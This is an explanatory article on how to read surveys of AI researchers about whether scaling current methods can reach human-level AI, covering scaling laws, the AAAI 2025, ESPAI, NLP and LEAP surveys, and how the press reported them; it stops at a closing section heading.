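# Surveys of AI researchers on whether scaling current methods can reach human-level AI, and how to interpret them

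## What do these surveys ask, and what do the terms mean?

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), 76% of the AI researchers who answered the question thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive work. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they meant, because "scaling", "current approaches" and "AGI" each have several meanings in the field.

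Most surveys of AI researchers ask when human-level AI will arrive, not whether scaling current methods can reach it. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Its questions about human-level AI ask for dates and probabilities without specifying how it would be built.

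### Scaling and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, developers feed it text, have it predict the next token (a word or a fragment of a word), and slightly adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Scaling means increasing the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the computing power, or "compute", used in training, while leaving the underlying method largely unchanged.

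A scaling law is a formula that relates size to prediction error. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured the loss of each, a number that falls as a model puts more probability on the token that really comes next. With enough data and training, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

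L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

For a model with 880 million parameters, the fraction in the brackets is 100,000, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of about 2.40. A model ten times larger would have a loss of 2.01, and one a hundred times larger 1.69, though both figures are extrapolations beyond the sizes in the experiments. Because the loss is an average of negative logarithms, it can be converted back into a probability. The smallest of these models typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 9%, the middle one 13% and the largest 18%.

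The loss falls steadily with scale, but large reductions require very large increases in scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The exponent for compute is even smaller, at 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same exponents for parameters and data and interprets them as diminishing returns.

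The formula also holds only if parameters and data grow together. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text, or the extra parameters are partly wasted. The curve must also flatten out somewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds a constant to the formula to represent the floor that the loss approaches. It treats the law as a local description, because the slope differs between experimental regimes. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, size mattered far more than design, and making a network deeper or wider with the same number of parameters changed the loss by only a few percent.

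Predicting whether a larger model will be able to debug a program or plan an experiment also requires a link from loss to performance on tasks, and that link is much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling experiment and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other tasks, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, or showed no clear trend. Small details of the test set-up also affected the results. One test of common-sense questions gave an erratic curve in one laboratory's set-up and a clean one in another's, which used a different number of answer choices.

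However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points to work in which loss corresponded closely to capability across changes in model size and design, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. The two findings are compatible, because models with the same loss can tend to have similar abilities without this helping much to predict which abilities will come with a loss no model has reached. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better measurement may make the relationship more predictable.

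People who disagree about whether scaling will lead to AGI can still accept the same scaling law. They disagree about which capabilities the next reduction in loss will bring, which the formula doesn't predict.

### What counts as a "current approach"

The 2020 scaling law describes pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers now also use computing power outside pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes pretraining as a run of weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good outputs. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can run reinforcement learning at a large scale without a human judging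 every attempt.

Models also use computing power when they run. A "reasoning" model works through intermediate steps before it gives its final answer, and more steps require more computing power. Developers also build agent software, or "scaffolding", around a model so that it can make plans, use tools and pursue a goal over a long series of actions. This software may need little computing power of its own, but it runs the model repeatedly.

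According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training done after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use, although larger pretraining runs continued to help. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a shift from scaling pretraining compute to scaling the compute used to run models, and notes that some of this running may be part of training a new model inside the laboratory. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists pretraining, reinforcement learning, compute at the time of use and agent scaffolding as drivers of progress, and wrote in October 2026 that all four had kept working so far. Todd had earlier called agents "the next stage of scaling", a sense of "scaling" that the 2020 formula does not cover.

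This leaves two ways to read the AAAI question. On the strict reading, "scaling up current approaches" means building larger versions of models trained as they were at the time of the survey. On the broad reading, it means continuing deep-learning research as a whole, including work on reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agents. A researcher who thinks that more pretraining will help little, but that reinforcement learning on harder and harder tasks will lead to AGI, should answer "unlikely" on the strict reading and "likely" on the broad one.

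Press coverage mostly took the strict reading. Fortune (2025) reported the result alongside a remark by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), and suggested that most academics agreed. The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the survey's phrase was "current AI approaches", which could also include robotics, image recognition and systems that learn by playing games.

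Even under the strict reading, some methods are hard to classify. By early 2025 some developers were already training models to reason at length, and the AAAI report's chapter on reasoning mentions "large reasoning models" as a line of research. Respondents could reasonably have considered that a current approach or a departure from one.

The whole deep-learning programme includes building larger versions of existing models, so anything that enlargement alone could achieve, the programme could achieve too. A respondent who doubts that the programme can reach AGI must therefore also doubt that enlargement alone can, but one who doubts enlargement may still believe in the programme. If the respondents' views were consistent and they meant the same thing by AGI, at least 76% of them doubted the strict claim, that larger models alone could reach it, and at most 76% doubted the broad claim, that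 deep learning could. This holds however each respondent read the question.

### AGI, HLMI and full automation

AGI has no agreed definition. Brookings lists several, including psychologist Gary Marcus's, which requires flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. METR, a group that measures what AI models can do, includes a five-level scheme from Google DeepMind in its short guide *AGI*. Under that 2023 scheme, the chatbots of the time already counted as "Emerging AGI". The guide also mentions financial definitions, such as a system that generates $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* proposes a measurable standard based on human cognitive abilities, arguing that the lack of a concrete definition hides how far today's systems are from human-level cognition.

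The ESPAI surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask separately about full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also concern feasibility, so a job counts as automatable even if no employer has automated it.

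| Term | What machines must be able to do | Physical work | Must they be cheaper than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, in OpenAI's 2018 charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not specified | Not specified |
| AGI, as METR uses it | Do the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that take months | Left out | Not specified |
| HLMI, in Grace and colleagues | Do every task better than human workers | Included | Yes |
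| FAOL, in Grace and colleagues | Do every occupation better than human workers | Included | Yes |

HLMI is a much higher bar than most versions of AGI. "Every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery, and a machine that did both very well but at ten times the human price would still fall short. A system could therefore meet METR's definition years before anyone reached HLMI, so a forecast for HLMI should not be read as a forecast of AGI. The definition also matters for the scaling question, because a researcher might expect larger models to take over most office work but doubt that they will ever fix a boiler.

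HLMI and FAOL seem to be almost the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Grace and colleagues make this point too, and say they do not know why respondents have consistently put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI.

### Three kinds of question

Respondents to the AAAI item judge a statement. Questions like this are quick to answer and show which way opinion leans, but people may interpret the answer options differently. "Unlikely" may mean a 5% chance to one respondent and 35% to another. ESPAI has a similar question, on whether AI that does nearly all research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold, but its answer options have numbers attached, so "even chance" means 41–60%. Respondents may also choose "unlikely" for different reasons. One may believe that neural networks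 lack something essential, while another thinks that scaling would work in principle but that data or electricity will run out first. And because the AAAI statement has no date, events could prove the sceptics wrong but hardly ever right, since somebody can always build a larger model.

In a probability question, respondents estimate the chance that a specified event will happen by a specified year, such as the chance of HLMI within ten years. They have to express their uncertainty as a number, and once the ten years are over, anyone can compare the forecasts with what happened. The answers don't show how respondents expect HLMI to be achieved. A respondent who gives HLMI a 50% chance within twenty years may expect it to come from larger versions of today's models or from an idea that nobody has had yet.

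In questions about dates, respondents are instead given a probability and name the year by which they think HLMI is that likely to arrive. A respondent might put the chance of HLMI at 10% within five years, 50% within twenty-five and 90% within eighty. News reports tend to treat the 50% date as the predicted date, although this respondent thinks HLMI is as likely as not to come later and sees a real chance of it coming very soon. Again, the answer doesn't show which route the respondent expects to lead to HLMI.

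The results for any of these questions describe only the people who replied. The response rate is the share of invited people who take part in a survey. When it is low, those who didn't reply could hold quite different views, and the percentages wouldn't show it.

Surveys can ask for the probability of an event by a given year, or for the year by which it reaches a given probability. People given fixed years forecast later dates than people given fixed probabilities, even though in principle both questions describe the same relationship between year and probability. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks. ESPAI randomly assigns each version to half its respondents, which lets its organisers measure the difference, and its headline dates combine the answers from both. Grace and colleagues treat both kinds of answer as points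 on a single curve. They take three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fit a smooth curve through them, and average the curves.

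## What have researchers answered when asked directly about scaling?

Few surveys have asked AI researchers directly about scaling, and people usually cite the AAAI survey. A 2022 survey of language researchers gets less attention, although its question was more precise and its organisers also asked respondents to guess how their colleagues would answer.

### How AAAI ran its survey

AAAI, a scientific society, ran the survey as part of a larger report on where AI research was heading. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, invited 24 experienced researchers to write the report. They worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics, including reasoning, agents, hardware, ethics and AGI. Some chapters had outside contributors. Those for the AGI chapter were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft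 Research.

Rossi also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community", so the society's staff prepared and sent out a questionnaire on the report's topics. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, and about 20% were students. By region, 53% were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Each chapter summarizes the answers on its topic, and the 76% comes from the summary in the AGI chapter.

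Rossi's introduction, which describes the survey, doesn't give the number of people the society invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate from it. It also gives dates for the whole project but not for the questionnaire, and a difference of a few months could have affected the answers. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, in January 2025. Somebody answering in the summer of 2024 would hardly have counted such models as a current approach, but by February 2025 many respondents might have.

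### How many people answered the AGI questions?

News reports usually give the result as 76% of 475 researchers, which would be 361 people. The real number is probably much smaller, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% of them, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31%, or about 147, answered those on embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment).

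Readers can calculate the number of respondents for two more topics from the percentages. In its ethics chapter, AAAI reports figures such as 71.88%, 49.38% and 60.62%, which are 115, 79 and 97 out of 160. In the chapter on agents, 68.86%, 54.49% and 29.34% are 115, 91 and 49 out of 167. Each group is about a third of the survey's 475 respondents.

If about as many people answered the AGI questions as answered those on these four topics, the 76% represents between 110 and 200 researchers. In a random sample of that size, chance would move the result by five to seven percentage points either way, far too little to erase the majority.

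The larger problem is that the people who choose to answer on a topic aren't a random sample, even of those who filled in the questionnaire. The embodied AI chapter, chaired by Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, includes a warning about this. Of those who answered on embodied AI, 74% said it was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 79% of those who answered on reasoning said that topic was relevant to theirs. It's hard to say which way this selection would push the AGI answers, because the topic presumably attracts both people who are trying to build AGI and people who think it gets too much attention.

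### What did respondents think was missing?

The AAAI scaling question didn't cover what the sceptics would add, but answers elsewhere in the questionnaire give some idea. In the reasoning section, respondents estimated the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Symbolic techniques apply explicit rules to explicit statements, as a logic solver does. Of the respondents, 61.8% put the minimum at half or more, including 24.8% at three quarters or more. The other 38.2% put it at a quarter or less.

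At face value, about 62% of this group thought that neural networks alone would not reach human-level reasoning, so they doubted the broad claim and not just the strict one. This figure can't be combined directly with the 76% because different people answered the two sets of questions. Still, it suggests that many AAAI members' doubts went beyond model size.

The question is strange, though, because the percentage is undefined. It could refer to lines of code, computing time or steps in an argument. The two groups also add up to 100%, with nobody between a quarter and a half, so respondents probably chose from widely spaced options. If so, someone who thought the answer was about 40% would have had to round up or down, and rounding up would have put them in the majority.

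It is also unclear what counts as symbolic. AAAI's chapter on factual accuracy lists calculators, databases and formal reasoning systems among the tools that language models already use. A model that writes and runs a program relies on symbolic software for the steps that most need to be exact. One respondent might call this system a neural network with a few added tools, and another might call it half symbolic. The second could say that human-level reasoning requires a 50% symbolic share and still expect current kinds of agents to reach it.

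The same respondents defined reasoning fairly loosely. Only 37.4% said a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and only 23.7% said it must use a formal system and a solver. The chapter responds that the field may need to communicate the successes of formal methods better. Two of its three chairs, Christian Bessiere and Holger Hoos, specialize in such methods, so the summary partly disputes the respondents' views.

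Other answers suggest that many respondents wanted new kinds of neural networks rather than less reliance on them. In the section on factual accuracy, respondents rated six ways to make AI systems more truthful. New neural network architectures ranked first, with 73% rating research on them important or very important, followed by external fact-checking tools at 70%. New architectures also ranked first for trustworthiness, at 77%. A researcher who expects the next advance to come from a better kind of neural network doubts the strict claim but may still accept the broad one. However, respondents could want more research on new architectures without thinking AGI depends on them.

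Of the respondents who answered the section on embodiment, 75% agreed that it was important for the future of AI research. In written comments on agents, some respondents called for systems in which language models play a part without dominating, and several questioned whether language models were essential or just the current trend. So those who doubt scaling may largely agree that larger versions of current systems won't be enough, but disagree about what else is needed.

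In the AGI section, 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, which 23% preferred. This result isn't evidence for the 76%, because it concerns what researchers ought to aim for, and people with opposite forecasts can give the same answer. Someone who thinks AGI is far off might prefer to work on useful, safe systems, and so might someone who is alarmed because they think the next model could be AGI.

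In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) quote both results. They classify the AAAI survey as one that asks scientists to reflect on their own field, and contrast it with surveys that treat researchers as experts able to predict the future. This description fits the question about priorities well but the scaling question less well, because a judgement about whether larger systems will produce AGI is a forecast, even without a date.

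### How did the press report the result?

Journalists changed the AAAI finding in several ways. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reported that the majority doubted "the current technology of large language models" would lead to AGI. The Decoder also put language models in its headline, but its article referred to "existing AI systems", which is closer to the original. TechSpot described the question as being about "adding more computing power and data to current AI models", which is a reasonable paraphrase of the strict reading but rules out the broad one.

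The panel itself described the result in both the broad and the strict sense, so it's hard to blame reporters for choosing one. In its summary of the AGI answers, the panel took them as a sign of doubt about "whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient", which is the broad reading. But in IBM's *Beyond big models*, Rossi argued for "integrating different approaches, not just making models bigger", which addresses the strict reading. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who was also on the panel, criticised the "vast investments in scaling" in a comment that TechSpot quoted from New Scientist.

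Gizmodo's change was more serious. Its article, *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, attributed the verdict to "a panel of hundreds of artificial intelligence researchers", which merges the 24 invited authors with the 475 people who filled in the questionnaire. "Wrong path" is also a much stronger claim than the one respondents judged. A researcher who thinks that very large models are an essential part of AGI, but that two or three further ideas are also needed, would say that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed but wouldn't say that the field had taken the wrong path.

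TechSpot also added that researchers saw diminishing returns on investment in scaling. Some of them surely did, but the 76% figure doesn't show why respondents answered as they did. TechSpot further claimed that the survey showed "growing skepticism", but a single survey can't show growth, and the best earlier evidence suggests that scepticism about scaling was already widespread three years before.

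### What did language researchers think in 2022?

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They ran the survey in May and June 2022, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The organisers sought active researchers, defined as anyone with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. By their count, 6,323 people qualified. They advertised on mailing lists, on Twitter and at a conference in Dublin, and promised to donate $10 to charity for each response. The survey was completed by 480 people, including 327 who met the definition, about 5% of all who qualified. The published results cover only these 327. About 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry, and 58% were in the United States.

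One statement respondents judged was that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, be "sufficient to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". They could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, and the instructions were to choose a "weakly" option even for a slight preference. Respondents could also call the question ill-posed, say they didn't know enough, or decline to answer, and the percentages exclude these responses.

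Only 17% agreed, even weakly, which means that 83% disagreed at least weakly.

This statement is clearer than AAAI's in two ways. "Established existing techniques" refers fairly clearly to the methods of spring 2022, which fits the strict reading of scaling. The statement also allows for all the computing power and data that could exist this century, so respondents who only expected money or chips to run out in the next decade had no reason to disagree. Most of the 83% must therefore have doubted the techniques.

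On the other hand, the word "any" makes the statement easy to reject, because a single exception is enough. A researcher might have expected larger models to handle translation, summarising and question answering, but rejected the statement because they didn't expect the same for translating a language with hardly any written texts. The statement is also about NLP, not AGI, so the 17% can't be compared with the 24% of AAAI respondents who didn't choose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

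In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. Since 83% rejected the scaling statement, at least 40% must have held both views, give or take the few who declined to take a side on one of the statements. These researchers thought that large models were moving the field toward AGI but that enlarging them would not be enough, so a headline saying the field is on the wrong path would misdescribe their position.

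About half of respondents (51%) thought a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The share rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other kinds of data. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, as they did "AGI", and asked respondents to use whatever definition they thought the community should adopt.

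The sample was flawed, since 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter and the United States was overrepresented compared with the membership of the field's main association. But having too many Americans probably didn't exaggerate the scepticism. Among American respondents, 61% said that text-only models could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans, and people who said so were also more likely to believe in scaling. With fewer Americans, support for the scaling statement might have been even lower than 17%, although this depends on the views of Asian researchers, who were badly underrepresented.

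Language models now do most of what NLP researchers built separate systems for in 2022, in large part because of much larger training runs. But developers have also added methods that were not in standard use then, such as large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One could therefore argue either that the 83% underestimated scaling or that they were right to expect something new. The statement's wording favours the second reading, because it concerns techniques that already existed, but many of the doubters had different additions in mind. Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of assumptions that experts design into a system.

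### Were these answers only about scaling?

Respondents' answers about scaling correlated with their views on other matters. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of answers along which respondents differ most. The main combination, which they labelled "scaling maximalism", accounted for 11.7% of the variation. People at one end thought that language models could understand language, that the field did not focus too much on scale and that linguistic structure was unnecessary. They also tended to think that the carbon footprint of large models was not a major concern.

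The carbon footprint of larger models affects whether people like the idea of building them, but not whether the models will solve translation. Similarly, respondents who said that the field focused too much on scale were more likely to say that private companies had too much influence over the field. The correlation was 0.43, the strongest between any two questions from different parts of the survey.

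Researchers' technical judgement could be producing their attitudes, since someone who thinks that scaling won't work has good reason to resent the electricity it uses and the companies that promote it. For some people, the attitude could instead be producing the judgement. An academic who can't afford to train a large model has an interest in believing that the important discoveries lie elsewhere, and someone employed to train one has an interest in believing the opposite. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, and none of the correlations is very strong. The organisers caution against dividing the field into two camps.

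### What did researchers think their colleagues believed?

Respondents also guessed what share of the field would agree with each statement by choosing one of five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). For the scaling statement, the average guess was 47% and the true figure was 17%, the largest error in the survey. The table shows this result alongside those for some of the other statements.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
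|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| Text-only models could understand language | 51% | 49% |
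| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |

Some of the gap between the guesses and actual opinion probably arose because people who have no idea how others will answer tend to guess somewhere around the middle, and Michael and colleagues counted a guess in the 40–60% band as 50%. The average guess may not mean, then, that researchers believed half their colleagues were enthusiasts for scaling. In the first five rows of the table, where opinion was lopsided, the average guess is always closer to 50% than the true figure is. Michael and colleagues also note that guesses about the scaling statement varied a lot, as one would expect if many people were unsure.

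The two statements about linguistic structure and expert-designed assumptions provide a better test. About half of respondents agreed with each, so respondents who were unsure and guessed near 50% would have been about right. But the average guesses were at least 12 percentage points too low. Uncertainty alone doesn't explain why respondents underestimated their colleagues' faith in these older ideas. So respondents did overestimate the field's enthusiasm for scaling, though perhaps by less than 30 points.

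Respondents also overestimated the popularity of scaling when asked to name the most likely source of influential advances over the following ten years. They expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer, but better formulation of problems and tasks came first, with 33%. Only 12% of respondents had predicted that.

Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of very large models, such as Google's PaLM, did not reflect what most researchers thought. This seems plausible, because PaLM had come out the month before the survey opened, and a new record gets more attention than a colleague's private doubts. Sceptics can easily think few others share their view, even when they are in a majority of more than four to one, as they were here.

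This is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of what "most AI researchers" think, even an AI researcher's. The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5. A survey with a poor sample may still be more accurate than an insider's impression.

The 2022 result also makes the AAAI survey's 76% less surprising, even after the public enthusiasm of 2024. A large majority of NLP researchers had already rejected a similar claim before ChatGPT was released and before most of the money arrived. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they can't show whether scepticism rose or fell in between. But they make it unlikely that a consensus in favour of scaling existed among academic researchers in 2022 and then collapsed.

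### Asking which approaches will contribute

For their survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, including highly cited AI researchers and people who had attended AGI conferences. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked.

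Nearly half of respondents chose cognitive science, more than chose any other option. About 40% chose artificial neural networks, a little over a third chose faster hardware, and a similar share chose large datasets. About a fifth chose logic-based systems. The ingredients of scaling were therefore reasonably popular, but less so than cognitive science. Neural networks trained on large datasets with fast hardware have since produced most of the field's progress.

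This format doesn't show whether respondents thought any approach would be enough, but it lets them express a view that the later surveys did not allow. Somebody who ticked neural networks, hardware, datasets and cognitive science was saying that scale would matter a great deal and that other ideas would matter too. The same person would probably have had to answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question.

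## When do researchers expect human-level AI, and does that fit with their doubts about scaling?

On average, respondents in the 2023 round of ESPAI gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. In a survey AAAI published in March 2025, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone who doubts scaling can still think new methods are likely enough to arrive in time.

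### How ESPAI arrives at a date

AI Impacts has run ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. For the 2023 round it wrote to around 20,000 researchers, according to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods. These were all the people it could find contact details for who had recently published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, IJCAI and AAAI, or in the journal JMLR. Earlier rounds covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid people to take part. It also tested the questions beforehand by having people talk through what they thought each one meant.

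Each respondent gets a random subset of the questions, to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. Grace and colleagues report that 1,714 people answered the HLMI question in 2023 and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor. The 2047 date for HLMI therefore comes from about 62% of the 2,778 respondents. Because the assignment was random, this group should resemble the whole.

ESPAI collects three pairs of year and probability from each person. Half of the respondents see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years each will take. The other half usually see 10, 20 and 50 years and estimate the probability for each. The answers can span more than a century. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, reports median answers for full automation of labor of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

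The organisers fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its curve climbs from zero towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set how soon and how gradually. Because the curve always approaches 100%, it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. A researcher who holds that view ends up with a curve on which HLMI comes very late.

The published date is the year in which the average of these curves crosses 50%. This doesn't mean that half of researchers expect HLMI by then, and the average may not match any individual's estimate. If five researchers gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and five gave it 10%, the average would be 50%, although none of the ten put the chance at 50%.

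Respondents to the HLMI question also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes events such as a world war or a long ban on AI research, so their dates are somewhat earlier than they would be in a forecast that allowed for such disruptions.

### How have the dates moved?

| ESPAI round | Respondents | Venues | Year of a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away at the time |
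|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened by about the six years that had passed. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the 2022 result as 2059, which later publications changed to 2060.

In the next round, just over a year later, the date moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT and then GPT-4 between the two surveys. The new survey also added four venues, which could have brought in people with different opinions, but Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had very similar views to the full sample. Chance is not a good explanation either, because if opinion had not changed, a difference this large among people who saw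 fixed probabilities would occur in about one in 10,000 surveys.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both rounds asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and building a payment website. Respondents moved their forecasts for these tasks one year earlier on average, and moved 11 of them later. Most of the 32 forecasts were within ten years, so they had less room to move, but the change for human-level AI, 13 years out of 37, is still large by comparison. Respondents therefore seem to have revised their view of human-level AI more than their view of the tasks leading up to it.

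In October 2023, researchers on average saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, about four years away. The earlier estimate was 2029.

The error band around the 2023 forecast was narrower because the survey had four times as many respondents, which let the organisers estimate the average more precisely. Individual forecasts remained very far apart, so, as Grace and colleagues point out, the narrower band doesn't show that researchers had come closer to agreeing.

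A separate 2019 survey shows why it helps to keep asking the same questions. Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI also used at first, and 524 took part. Their median respondent gave a 2% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, for instance by causing human extinction. The ESPAI median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts notes that the two questions were similar but not identical. Because the wording differed, we can't tell whether the 2019 respondents were less worried, and the same problem affects any comparison of predicted dates between surveys.

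The fourth round of ESPAI took place in December 2024, while AAAI was preparing its own report, but AI Impacts didn't post the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that expectations had moved earlier again. Todd highlights the median forecast that AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, however, AI had already solved hundreds of important open problems.

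That forecast is hard to reconcile with the earlier HLMI date. HLMI covers the work of mathematicians too, so a consistent forecaster can't expect it before AI can solve famous mathematical problems. Yet 2054 is seven years later than the HLMI date of 2047 from the previous round. The two figures come from different groups of respondents, and one is a median while the other comes from an average of curves. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat 2047 as accurate to within a few years.

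### What does the LEAP panel expect?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a more recent source of predicted dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a series of monthly surveys of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Unlike ESPAI, which contacts authors afresh for each round, LEAP returns to the same panel, so its organisers can see whether individuals have changed their minds.

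The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked about AGI. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, a system had to meet two conditions to count. It had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. And running it could cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. It also had to be commercially available. (A footnote in the same write-up has a shorter definition, which compares AI with the best human performance and sets no limit on cost.)

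Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of the LEAP panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. Experts gave median estimates of 80% and 2050, and superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI this century. Experts gave a 25% probability by 2039 and a 75% probability by 2065, again assuming that it happens before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 removes that assumption:

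- By 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- By 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- By 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, not 2050. This is approximate because it multiplies one median by another, but it's the fairer number to compare with ESPAI's 2047. The range from 2039 to 2065 reflects uncertainty about the date within the forecasts, not disagreement among the experts.

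One might have expected LEAP's dates to be earlier than ESPAI's, because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, allows AI to cost more than people and lets it fail at a tenth of the tasks in each job. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after much progress in AI. Other differences could make LEAP's dates later. ESPAI asks only whether machines could do the work, while LEAP requires a product on the market that a majority of panelists accept as qualifying. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI systems.

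Other forecasts differ by even more. In 2023, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website that Grace and colleagues cite, was 2039. By 2025 it had dropped to 2031. Different definitions must explain some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it.

The LEAP panel has gradually come to expect AI to be more important. In the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the average for experts rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and for superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

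The public also expects slower technical progress. METR measures how long software tasks would take a human expert and how often AI models complete them. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. The median year was 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

### Can researchers doubt scaling and still expect HLMI by 2047?

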